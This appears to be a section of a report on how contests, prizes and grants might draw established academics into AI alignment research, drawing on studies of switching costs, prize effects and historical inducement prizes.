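A professor who moves into alignment gives up much more than a student does. The professor spends months learning a new literature, publishes less in the meantime, and starts again as an unknown. Economists call these losses a switching cost. To attract established academics, an alignment contest has to make up for them, with money or something else.

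In the contest model, a switching cost limits entry just as preparation time does, so the prize has to grow with the square of the number of entrants. Suppose that moving to a new topic costs a professor $100,000. To attract five professors, the prize must be at least 25 times that, or $2.5 million. Each professor would then do $400,000 worth of research, and each of the four losers would be $500,000 worse off. The five would break even on average, but hardly any academic could afford to risk that loss.

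### What a change of direction costs

The $100,000 in that example is invented. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the real cost for biomedical scientists using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the calls are often for work that few scientists are already proposing.

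Scientists can shift their research towards a call's topic and apply, or carry on as before and seek an ordinary grant. Myers measured how far each scientist would have to shift by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. The software he used gives two documents a high similarity score if both make heavy use of the same topics. Other things being equal, a shared topic adds to the score in proportion to 1/f, where f is how often the topic appears across all documents, so sharing a rare topic such as the Zika virus raises the score more than sharing a common one such as cells.

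Myers then estimated how similarity and money affected the decision to apply. Across about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, the average chance of an application was 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the model, making a call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while making the sum on offer one standard deviation larger raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists to a call had an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

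He also had to allow for competition, because a call that offers more money attracts more rivals, and applicants can't see how many there will be. He predicted how likely each scientist was to apply, then added up the probabilities to estimate how many rivals an applicant would have expected.

Judging by the relative effects of money and similarity, a scientist would want a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it) to move one standard deviation away from past work. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million a year. Myers's article for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimated that a 30% change in direction would take about $4 million, much more than any of NIH's common grants provide. Changes of that size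 are still common in his data, presumably often because scientists have their own reasons to make them.

A standard deviation is a small change of topic. In his online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project would be a vaccine to protect the monkeys from simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be one standard deviation closer to the Zika work. According to the estimate, the virologist would want four times the expected funding to choose the immunodeficiency project over the dengue one. A move from vaccines to AI alignment would be so much larger that the estimate can't be used to work out how much funding it would take.

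Myers also asked whether the money changed what the winners studied. NIH's review panels score applications by scientific field, but institutes that specialise in particular diseases fund them from separate budgets, so two equally good applications can have different chances of success. He compared such applications and found that winners published more than losers and that winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

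Myers concludes that the calls may still more than make up for their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists. The 2018 draft was more cautious and described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar.

### Why computer scientists may be cheaper to move

Laboratory equipment is part of the cost of switching topics in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece often costs more than $100,000, and a new topic may require several. A theorist who takes up ELK needs little more than time and the report. Machine learning researchers need expensive computers, but they can study a model's honesty on the same ones they used to study its accuracy.

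Other obstacles to changing topic are harder to avoid than the cost of equipment. Scientists' training shapes which ideas they notice and how well they judge them, and they also have preferences about what they work on and colleagues whose opinions matter to them. These obstacles may be as great for a computer scientist as for a virologist, or greater if the new subject has few journals and an unfamiliar vocabulary. Myers's estimate combines the cost of equipment with everything else, so a funder can't subtract equipment to get an estimate for computer science.

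His dollars also differ from a contest's. An NIH grant pays for a laboratory's staff and materials, while a prize usually goes to the winner personally. Many academics would rather have $20,000 for themselves than for their laboratory, so a prize might buy more interest per dollar. But a professor who needs to hire a researcher before starting a project can't do so with money that may arrive only after the project ends.

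The importance of similarity between a researcher's current topic and the new one probably does carry over. It will cost a funder less to get a cryptographer to work on hidden messages between AI systems than on alignment in general, because the change of topic is smaller.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

Most alignment contests require researchers to change topic before any prize is awarded. Recognition prizes could work more slowly, by making a topic look worth joining. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

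Jin and colleagues compared each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline. They chose topics whose growth had been statistically indistinguishable from the prizewinner's on six measures in each of the ten years before the prize. They then followed all the topics for another ten years. The table shows how far ahead the prizewinning topics were by the end.

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
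|---|---|
| Papers published each year | 40% |
| Citations each year | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists publishing on the topic for the first time | 37% |
| Scientists among the most cited 5% in the discipline | 47% |

About 46% of the newcomers were at the start of their careers. The rest had presumably worked on something else before, which would make them the kind of established researcher that alignment funders hope to move. If a topic would otherwise have gained 100 newcomers a year, a 37% increase would mean 37 more, about 20 of them established.

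Extra funding does not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues checked 2,853 topics that had received NIH money and found that funding stayed flat after the prize. They also found that 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics. The other 40% did not, so a funder who created one prize could easily see no effect.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that the prizes caused the growth. Committees may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly, and matching on past growth can't rule this out. For example, a breakthrough shortly before a committee meets may both win the topic a prize and make it grow rapidly. The timing also raises doubt, because the prizewinning topics pulled ahead in the first year after the award, and a researcher who changed topic because of a prize would often need longer than that to publish.

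Topics also grew more after prizes for recent research, prizes within one discipline and prizes that came with money. Money had the weakest association, adding 1.9% to the growth in citations, compared with 5.3% for a prize within one discipline. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recency of the work was associated with a 14.6% rise. Uzzi told Physics World, in *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, that a prize for recent research gives people a sense that a boom is coming, while a prize for old work could suggest that the best discoveries are over.

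These results suggest that an alignment funder would do well to persuade a respected body in machine learning or mathematics to honour recent alignment papers, and that the amount of prize money would not matter much. OscarD's proposal for best-paper awards at major conferences comes close to this. But every prize in the study was well known enough to appear on Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to a new award from a small nonprofit.

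### What prizewinners study next

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, with contenders who had similarly brilliant records but did not win. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the medallists published less, partly because they had begun to study unfamiliar topics.

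*Prizes and Productivity*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, attributes about half of the fall in medallists' output to trying new topics, because papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to write. Mentoring does not explain the rest, since Priceonomics reports that medallists also took on fewer graduate students than the contenders did. The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* gives the French mathematician René Thom as an example of a medallist who changed topic. He won his medal for work in differential topology and may now be better known for catastrophe theory, which he developed later.

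Borjas and Doran's result fits the idea of switching costs. A medallist's reputation is secure, so a few years without papers do little harm, and other academics would take the same risk if failure hurt them less. The difficulty for a funder is that the winners chose their new topics themselves, and nothing suggests that they would have chosen the ones a sponsor wanted.

Borjas and Doran caution that other prizes may have different effects. Fields medallists are relatively young and have decades of work ahead. A researcher who wins $20,000 for an ELK proposal has much less security, and may need to publish in a conventional field the following year.

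Their findings are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues because the studies followed different people. After a prize, the winner may leave the topic while others enter it. This would help alignment if the newcomers outnumbered the people who left. But in a small field, losing one of the few people who understand a problem could do more harm than several newcomers could make up for in their first years.

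### Whether payment weakens interest

Most academics could earn more elsewhere, so they must do their work partly because it interests them. Some psychologists and economists worry that paying people for something they enjoy makes them enjoy it less, an effect called crowding out. A mathematician who thinks about a puzzle for pleasure may start to treat it as a job once someone offers $5,000 for the answer, and then decide that the pay is too low. If the effect is strong, a small prize could produce less work than no prize.

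Interest clearly matters in alignment contests. Karnofsky worked on ELK without being eligible for a prize, and Everitt cared more about recognition than money. Neither case shows that payment reduces interest. The fall in entries to the AI Alignment Prize might be a sign that it does, but readers who explained why they had stayed away mentioned the competition, the timing and the choice of winners. None complained that the money had spoiled their enjoyment.

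There is also some evidence that prize money doesn't greatly reduce scientists' motivation. Jin and colleagues raise the possibility that it could, but they found that topics grew slightly more when the prize came with money. Their measure covers whole topics, so it could miss a few people who lost interest. The San Diego app contest can't settle the question, because Graff Zivin and Lyons paid both the volunteers and the reluctant students, leaving no unpaid group for comparison. Garrabrant kept writing after he won money in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, but he was already a professional.

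None of this is a proper test of crowding out, which would have to follow people after the payments stop. An organiser could offer money to a random half of the people who express interest in a problem, end the payments after six months, and count who is still working on it a year later. If the payments had crowded out interest, fewer people in the paid half would still be working on the problem. The fading that Myers found among NIH grant winners differs from crowding out because their output seems to have drifted back towards that of the losers, not below it.

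Until someone runs such a test, funders have little reason to avoid prizes for fear of crowding out. They have more reason to worry that a large sum will make a contest look suspicious, which can put off people who don't care about the money.

### The dispute over the judges

That worry came up publicly when AI Alignment Awards opened its contests on goal misgeneralization and shutdown in late 2022. In the comments on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, Jan, a machine learning researcher, liked the idea of the contests but thought the panel of four judges would look "very weird" to others in his field. From a quick look at their profiles, he counted one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four. Its author, Lauro Langosco, was a doctoral student with ten citations. Jan imagined an outsider concluding that the alignment community was rich but could not persuade one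 senior machine learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He thought the judging would probably be fair and might reward good work, but he expected the large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community to look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He thought this would cancel out a significant part of the benefit. He acknowledged that the Inverse Scaling Prize raised some of the same concerns, but thought its more precise rubric, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced them.

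The organisers replied that they had chosen judges for their expertise in the two problems. Langosco was first author on the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Nate Soares was first author on a foundational paper on corrigibility. Soares also had more than 500 citations, and Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI. They conceded that the panel had no professors with thousands of citations, but thought this acceptable because they were mainly looking for newcomers. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel would be better, all else being equal, but thought these problems were not ready for precise criteria. Several machine learning researchers had seen the plans before the launch, and none had called them extremely weird.

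Jan was not convinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described if they looked up the judges. Some would conclude that people worried about alignment did not understand machine learning, and others that the alignment community looked down on peer review and normal scientific practice. He said the feedback from researchers could change his mind, depending on who had given it. He had singled out the panel because it seemed easy to fix, and had already offered to suggest other judges.

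The corrigibility researcher who doubted the value of 500-word essays also wondered how Soares and John Wentworth, as judges, would treat modest proposals. He associated them with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, which he described as a minority opinion within AI safety, and he volunteered to join the panel to balance it. He also thought that calling an essay contest a research contest might offend professional researchers.

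Neither side had good evidence about how outsiders would react. Jan was guessing about one laboratory, and the organisers did not name the researchers they had consulted. They could easily have settled much of the question by showing two versions of the announcement, with different panels, to machine learning researchers who had seen neither, and asking whether they would enter the contest or recommend it to a student.

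The organisers reasonably replied that they wanted newcomers, but this does not fully answer the objection. Many promising newcomers are doctoral students who ask a supervisor before spending a month on something. A supervisor who finds the panel strange may advise against it, even if the student does not mind.

Prize money does not make up for the risk of looking foolish to colleagues, and may increase it. Myers's appendix mentions two studies in which researchers from neighbouring fields moved into a topic after a retraction or a scientist's untimely death, probably because they then faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. Alignment has a small group of well-known insiders, and academics from other fields may see a contest judged entirely by them as more gatekeeping.

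Rethink Priorities considered similar difficulties when it investigated a much larger prize. It suggested asking respected figures in machine learning to endorse the contest and the importance of the problem, without vouching for the quality of existing alignment research. It also warned that a judging process that seemed illegitimate could stop the intended audience from taking part.

### Mainstream topics attract more entrants

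The Center for AI Safety has run contests on several topics and noticed that more people took part when the topic was already part of mainstream research. Rethink Priorities attributes this observation to Oliver Zhang and concludes that a funder should wait until a well-cited paper has formalised a topic before launching a massive prize on it. Rethink Priorities gives no entry figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

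Myers found that similarity to past work matters more than money when academics consider changing topic. When Hendrycks and his colleagues ran the Trojan Detection Challenge, for instance, computer scientists had already published detectors that entrants could improve. A researcher who knew that literature could start immediately, and could explain the project to a head of department without mentioning superhuman AI.

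A contest on a mainstream topic may attract more people because they have to change less to enter, and some would have worked on something similar anyway. If 100 people enter a contest on image classifiers and ten enter one on ELK, the ELK contest may still have redirected more research. To find out how many people changed topic, an organiser should compare entrants' earlier papers with the contest problem, as Myers did with NIH's calls, instead of counting entries.

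Organisers who wait for a topic to become mainstream also end up offering a prize when it is least needed. Those who don't want to wait can try to write the well-cited paper themselves. The Alignment Research Center's long report on ELK served this purpose. According to Rethink Priorities, an ideal contest question bears on the hardest parts of alignment, but outside researchers can learn it quickly, without adopting an unusual worldview or guessing at other people's intuitions. Few alignment problems meet that description, and turning one into a clear question is itself difficult research.

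Academics who become familiar with the alignment problem may still not respect the field. Rethink Priorities warns that experts from other disciplines might find existing alignment work obscure or bad and decide that their own approaches are better. This would disappoint an organiser who wanted recruits, but some of those approaches might turn out to be good.

### Grants that pay for the move

A grant can support academics while they change topic. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about salaries, which fund close to full-time work, while a prize may attract ten hours of optional attention that might or might not lead to more.

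Most research grants are still meant to produce results, however. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant whose aim was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship, launched in 2022 for researchers who want to change fields, comes close. Physics Today (2024) describes finding a mentor in the new field and getting money to branch out as two keys to a successful switch. It also describes how Abbott, a particle physicist, realised in the mid-1980s that his field would have no new data for a long time and went looking for other problems. A lull like that makes switching easier even without funding, because a researcher gives up less by leaving a stalled field.

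The Alignment Project is the largest public attempt to use grants to bring academics into alignment research. Its first-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. More than 60 projects shared over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 (roughly $600,000) each, which is more than twice what the whole ELK contest paid out.

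The project can also give grantees computing resources and an expert from the Institute's alignment team to discuss ideas with. For an academic from another field, that expert can do some of what a mentor does. A contest with 197 entries could not offer each entrant anything similar.

The funding covered fields well beyond machine learning. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists computational complexity, economic theory, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography among them. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. It had no influence over who received grants, and its money went to projects that experts had already reviewed. Academics who worry about the independence of alignment research may find this arrangement easier to accept than a prize judged by a company's own staff.

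Two of the grants went to established researchers who can apply methods from elsewhere to a new problem, so they lose less by changing topic than someone who has to learn a new subject from the beginning. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2026) announced that its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang would each receive $165,000 for a year. Jiang will measure failures in language models that ordinary tests miss, using statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. Kong will test whether a statistical approach to updating a model while it is in use can correct misaligned behaviour.

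Kong's and Jiang's grants are far smaller than the extra $1 million a year in Myers's 2018 estimate. Computer scientists and statisticians may need less money than biomedical scientists to change topic, or the new topics may have been close to Kong's and Jiang's earlier work. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but the Institute could learn more by comparing all 60 or so projects with the grantees' earlier publications, and with the later work of applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

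Such a study would need to run for several years, because Myers's grant winners drifted back towards their earlier work after four or five years. An academic deciding whether to build a laboratory around alignment will want to know who will fund its third year. Kong and Jiang have the option of one more year of funding. The Institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

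## Very large prizes: precedents and proposals

In 2022 some funders considered a single prize of about £750 million. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has offered alignment researchers grants of up to £1 million. Rethink Priorities, which investigated the prize idea, cited the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, the Google Lunar X Prize and the eighteenth-century longitude rewards as precedents. OscarD adds the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and credits them with bringing varied talent into the field.

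### How the famous prizes turned out

| Prize | Target | Sum offered | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards, 1714 | Find a ship's longitude to within half a degree | Up to £20,000 | Clockmakers, astronomers and many amateurs | John Harrison's timekeeper met the standard, and he received most of the money in stages |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | Solve any of seven mathematical problems | $1 million each | Open to anyone | One award in 26 years, which the winner declined |
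| DARPA driving challenges, 2004–2007 | Build a vehicle that drives itself across a desert, and later through streets | $1 million, then $2 million, then $3.5 million | 106 teams in 2004, 195 in 2005 | No finishers in 2004, five in 2005, six in 2007 |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007 | Land a privately funded craft on the Moon, move 500 metres and send back video | Up to $30 million | About 30 teams | Nobody launched before the contest ended in 2018 |

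In 1714 sailors could work out their latitude from the height of the sun but had no reliable way to find their longitude. A clock that kept the time at home would solve the problem, because each hour of difference from local time corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude. To stay within half a degree, or two minutes of time, over a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, worked on the problem for decades. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, his fourth timekeeper was about five seconds out.

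The commissioners suspected that the first trial had succeeded by luck, so they demanded a second. They also wanted proof that other makers could copy the design. Harrison received £10,000 in 1765, and Parliament paid him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. There was a long dispute about whether he had met the target, even though it was numerical. The commissioners had also paid him several advances while he worked, so the best-known inducement prize was partly a grant.

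DARPA chose a target for driverless vehicles that anyone could check by watching. In the 2004 race across the Mojave Desert, the best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 19 months later, which a team from Stanford won and four other vehicles finished. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to run Google's work on driverless cars. The prize money was not the only cause of this progress, since many entrants already worked in robotics and DARPA gave some teams in its 2007 contest up to $1 million each for development.

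The lunar contest had an equally clear target, but the prize was too small for the job. SpaceIL, a former contestant, crashed a spacecraft into the Moon in 2019 after spending about $100 million, five times the first prize. The organisers had extended the deadline several times and paid more than $5 million for partial milestones, which kept some teams going, but none launched in time.

XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the lunar contest, now seems more willing to pay for partial success. In September it announced $4.55 million in awards from an $11 million competition on detecting and fighting wildfires (XPRIZE, 2026). Five teams shared $1.05 million for progress in detecting fires from space, although the judges found technical gaps that still prevent reliable real-time detection.

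### The Millennium problems and AI

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced its seven Millennium Prize problems in Paris in May 2000. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his award in 2010. He declined the money, as Physics Today's *Has another Millennium Prize math problem been solved?* (2010) reports. The same article describes a Hewlett-Packard researcher's claim to have solved a second problem, P versus NP, which is still open 16 years later.

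Two more of the problems may have been solved in 2026, both with AI's help. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it after 88 hours and spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy". In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the Lean community independently verified it the next day.

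Neither result has won a prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the process as "deliberately unhurried". After the Riemann announcement, the institute defended the slow pace again in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), saying that acceptance should come from human understanding as well as correctness.

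Prizes are easiest to judge in mathematics. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the problems were, and a computer can confirm within a day that a proof follows from its assumptions. In alignment, researchers would first have to agree on a statement that captures what they want, and no software can check whether it does.

### Whether money or honour does the work

The Clay Mathematics Institute says its aims are to show the public that mathematics is full of open problems, to stress the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. It did not set out to buy solutions. Perelman solved his problem and refused the $1 million. OpenAI had not claimed the money when it announced its result, and the prize would have been an odd reason for the project. Its 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours spread over several of the problems. Even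 at the $4 an hour that Anthropic's researchers reported for running a less capable system, that would cost about $3.5 million.

Economic historians have tried to separate the effects of money and honour. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies prizes for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents, and medals mattered more than money. The society set some prize categories by strict rotation rather than by choosing technologies that were already doing well, which makes it more likely that the prizes caused the change.

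However, a medal could help a manufacturer sell ploughs. Alignment researchers have no such customers, although a well-known award might bring them a job or a grant. The society also held its contests regularly for a century, so the study is better evidence for a lasting programme of modest prizes than for a single very large one.

Zorina Khan, another economic historian, is more sceptical. In *Inventing Prizes* (2015) she argues that several of the stories advocates tell, including the one about the longitude prize, are inaccurate and misleading. Jenny Kudymowa of Rethink Priorities summarises Khan's work as showing that many historical prizes were less successful than people believe, though Khan seems to accept that prizes are useful in some contexts. People who choose precedents from memory also tend to pick prizes that were won, and overlook those that weren't.

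Rethink Priorities also cites an earlier review by its staff that found only a weak link between a prize's size and its prestige. Kudymowa notes that some organisations deliberately keep their awards modest to attract clever individuals rather than large companies. These findings suggest that, for a funder with $1 billion, most of the money might attract very little additional interest.

### Karnofsky's question

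In 2022 Holden Karnofsky asked which concrete result in alignment would justify a $1 billion prize. A result might qualify because it showed many people how hard alignment is likely to be, or because it made an aligned outcome more likely. He also thought a prize could be worthwhile if pursuing the result led many people to do more relevant work than they already were. Such a prize could succeed even if nobody won it. He chose $1 billion only to show how large the opportunity might be.

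Karnofsky sorted existing alignment research by how well it suited newcomers and how much it mattered. Much of it fits into academic or engineering traditions but does not necessarily address the hardest parts of the problem. He suspected that some of this work had more to do with making AI systems impress human evaluators, for commercial reasons, than with preventing a catastrophe. Other researchers are motivated by the risk of catastrophe, but even very intelligent outsiders can hardly understand what they are trying to do.

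A large prize needs research that is both important and fairly easy for outsiders to take up. Karnofsky thought only a tiny share of alignment work met both conditions. He would have been glad to fund a noticeably larger share, though far less than half. He acknowledged that others thought well-scoped, important work was common. Hardly anyone was trying to settle the disagreement. He knew of fewer than ten people, including those working part-time, who focused mainly on comparing approaches to alignment.

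He could not describe an experiment, even a hypothetical one, that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He suggested finding a target by taking each line of research, imagining that it had gone as well as possible, and asking how confident one would then feel about deploying a very powerful system. The remaining gaps might suggest what a prize should reward. He thought a funder should do this before announcing a prize.

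A badly chosen target could do more harm than wasting the prize money. Karnofsky pointed out that a prize competes for limited attention and is meant to pull people away from their current work. If it drew a fifth of the roughly 1,000 people in alignment and control to the wrong problem for a year, the field would lose 200 person-years of work, worth about $27 million at a salary of $137,000, even if the sponsor paid out nothing. Karnofsky also wrote that it would be unfortunate to launch a prize and then realise that a different one would have been better. A sponsor who withdraws a prize at that point breaks a promise to everyone who has started work.

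Rethink Priorities also worried that outsiders who work on hard problems about advanced AI without understanding the risks could find ways to make systems more powerful rather than safer. Describing the problem without mentioning alignment might avoid spreading alarming ideas, but it could also excite people about powerful AI without giving them the reasons for caution.

### What an hour of research would cost

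Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much work a very large alignment prize would attract. Its researcher started from a claim that people had spent 1 million hours on P versus NP, the question whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. The researcher multiplied this by seven to get 7 million hours for all the Millennium problems over about 20 years, or 350,000 a year, and then guessed that a well-run alignment prize would attract a total of 175,000 hours, half of what the Millennium problems attract in one year.

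At that level of interest, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 an hour. The researcher doubted that entrants would respond very differently to $100 million. The smaller prize would cost about $570 an hour if it attracted the same amount of work, or $710 if it attracted 80% as much. The researcher also estimated a 5% chance that the prize would attract a quarter of the Millennium problems' total, or 1.75 million hours.

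| Assumption | Hours | Cost per hour, $1 billion | Cost per hour, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling success | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Exceptional success | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 |
| Middling success, starting figure ten times too high | 17,500 | $57,000 | $5,700 |
| Exceptional success, starting figure ten times too high | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |

Rethink Priorities took the starting figure from Superlinear, a website for research prizes, and nobody appears to have published a survey or calculation to support it. If the figure is ten times too high, the prize would produce less than nine years of full-time work for one person in the middle case. That would add about half of 1%, rather than more than 5%, to the 3.1 million hours that the researcher thought people had already spent on AI safety.

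A million hours on P versus NP is possible, but it would take many very persistent people. The MIT computer scientist Michael Sipser estimates that he has spent up to a decade on the problem, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). At 2,000 hours a year, a decade is 20,000 hours, so a million hours would take 50 people like him. Multiplying by seven adds another guess, because the other problems may have attracted much more or much less work.

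Even an accurate count would not show how much of the work the prizes caused. Stephen Cook framed P versus NP in 1971, 29 years before anyone offered $1 million for it, and mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. MIT Technology Review describes another researcher who planned to spend an hour or two thinking about P versus NP and spent about three months on it. If the prizes caused only a tenth of the work, the cost per additional hour is ten times higher, just as it would be if the count were ten times too high.

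The researcher later suggested starting from existing alignment contests instead. In the ELK contest, 197 proposals at 25 hours each would come to about 4,900 hours for $274,000. If effort rises with the square root of the prize, as in the contest model where each hour is more of a burden than the last, $1 billion would buy about 300,000 hours at $3,400 each. A $100 million prize would buy 94,000 hours at a little over $1,000 each. The 25 hours is one person's recollection of his own time, and the calculation leaves out any new entrants a larger prize would attract. The result for a $1 billion prize is still thousands of dollars an hour, close to the original estimate.

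These figures apply only if somebody wins. A sponsor who thinks the chance of paying out is one in ten expects to spend $100 million of the $1 billion, and the expected cost falls from $5,700 an hour to $570. An unpaid prize still has downsides, although some people on the Effective Altruism Forum see none because the sponsor keeps the money if nobody solves the problem. The sponsor has to keep the money available for years, and Rethink Priorities expected an unpaid prize to damage the reputation of a young field.

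Entrants can also estimate the chance of a payout. In the raffle model, a guaranteed $1 billion would draw almost $1 billion worth of work. At $50 an hour, the 175,000 hours in the middling case are worth less than $9 million. The model predicts about that much work if entrants think the chance that anyone will be paid is less than 1%.

Salaries look much cheaper than a very large prize. For $1 billion, a funder could pay 7,300 years of salary at $137,000, enough to employ everyone now working on alignment and control for about seven years. The difficulty would be finding that many additional people worth hiring. *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment* proposes offering large salaries to Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and sought-after engineers, whom a panel of leading alignment researchers would choose. This requires guessing who would be good at alignment, which a funder offering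 a prize doesn't have to do.

Rethink Priorities concluded that the prize should probably be $10 million to $100 million rather than $1 billion. It also considered a $1 million pilot, although running the contest might cost ten times as much as the prize. One adviser preferred several $10 million contests to a single $100 million one, because philosophers and people who build models may be drawn to different problems. DARPA's experience supports starting small, since it paid out no prize money for its first race and learned that the target was hard but worth another attempt.

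### Testing possible targets

A target for a very large prize should meet three conditions. Outsiders must be able to work on it, judges must be able to check a solution, and the solution must be worth the money. The table applies these conditions to targets that funders and forum users have suggested, and to a full solution to ELK. The first three targets in the table come from a list that the Future Fund published before its collapse.

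| Target | Can outsiders work on it? | Can judges check it? | Is it worth a very large sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything that a network the size of GoogLeNet does | Yes | Partly | Only if the method works on much larger systems |
| Make image classifiers almost impossible to fool | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Train a story-writing model that almost never describes an injury | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful |
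| Solve ELK in the worst case | Some can | Partly | Probably |
| Define the alignment problem clearly | Some can | No | Yes, if researchers adopt the definition |
| Prove that alignment is impossible | Mathematicians can | The proof, but not whether its assumptions are realistic | Yes, if the assumptions are realistic |
| Solve alignment | Yes, in principle | Only by opinion | Yes |

GoogLeNet is an image-recognition network from 2014 with several million parameters. Anyone can download it, and outsiders could work on it without accepting any theory about future AI. But the Future Fund's target was to reverse engineer 100% of it, and researchers have no agreed test for a complete explanation. A sponsor could require entrants to use only their explanation to predict the network's output on new pictures, but a copy of the network would pass that test without explaining anything. An explanation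 that people could follow might also take years of work that nobody could repeat on a language model thousands of times larger.

The target for image classifiers is easier to measure. An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. The Future Fund wanted near-perfect resistance to such attacks with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Judges could test every attack they knew, but a new one might succeed soon after they paid the prize. They could wait two years before paying, as the Clay Mathematics Institute does, but that is a long time in machine learning.

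The story-writing task was a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The task tests whether developers can make a model avoid one kind of failure almost completely without making its writing worse. To be 95% confident that the model fails in less than one in a million outputs, judges would need about 3 million randomly chosen outputs with no failures. Software would have to read most of them and might miss some injuries. Random tests are also weak evidence that the model would withstand someone deliberately looking for a prompt that makes it fail. A prize of a few million dollars might be reasonable for this task, but success would not show that a more capable system shared its developers' goals.

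These engineering targets resemble problems that prizes have helped solve, but a winner could meet the stated standard without making much progress on alignment. The theoretical targets are more closely connected to alignment but harder to judge.

*If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment* asks for problems that are concrete, achievable and useful as milestones. Its author wanted people to win quickly so that sponsors could learn from the results and offer more prizes, which is nearly the opposite of how the Millennium problems worked. One reader seriously proposed giving the first $1 million to whoever clearly defines the alignment problem. Another agreed that a definition would bring the field most of the way to solving it, but warned that an alignment prize could be much vaguer than the mathematical ones.

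The reader has pointed out a real gap, but a prize is a poor way to fill it. Any two researchers can write incompatible definitions, and a panel would have no standard for choosing between them. The winning definition would be worth little unless the people who disagreed with the panel accepted it anyway.

*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to a fear, before the first atomic bomb test, that the explosion might set fire to the air. If physicists had proved that it would, nobody would have gone ahead, and its author argues that a clear impossibility proof would similarly strengthen the case for regulating AI companies. The author accepted that getting the definitions right would be harder than raising the $10 million.

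A reader of *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* pointed out that such prizes normally reward a proof in either direction, so disproving the Riemann hypothesis would have won just as surely as proving it. The reader considered an impossibility proof very unlikely and would also have rewarded better arguments that alignment is difficult. Another objection, which the author conceded, was that a proof must make assumptions, and a company could reply that its system does not satisfy them. Maximilian Snyder's impossibility theorem about the shutdown problem, which earned $11,000, is a small example of what such a prize might produce.

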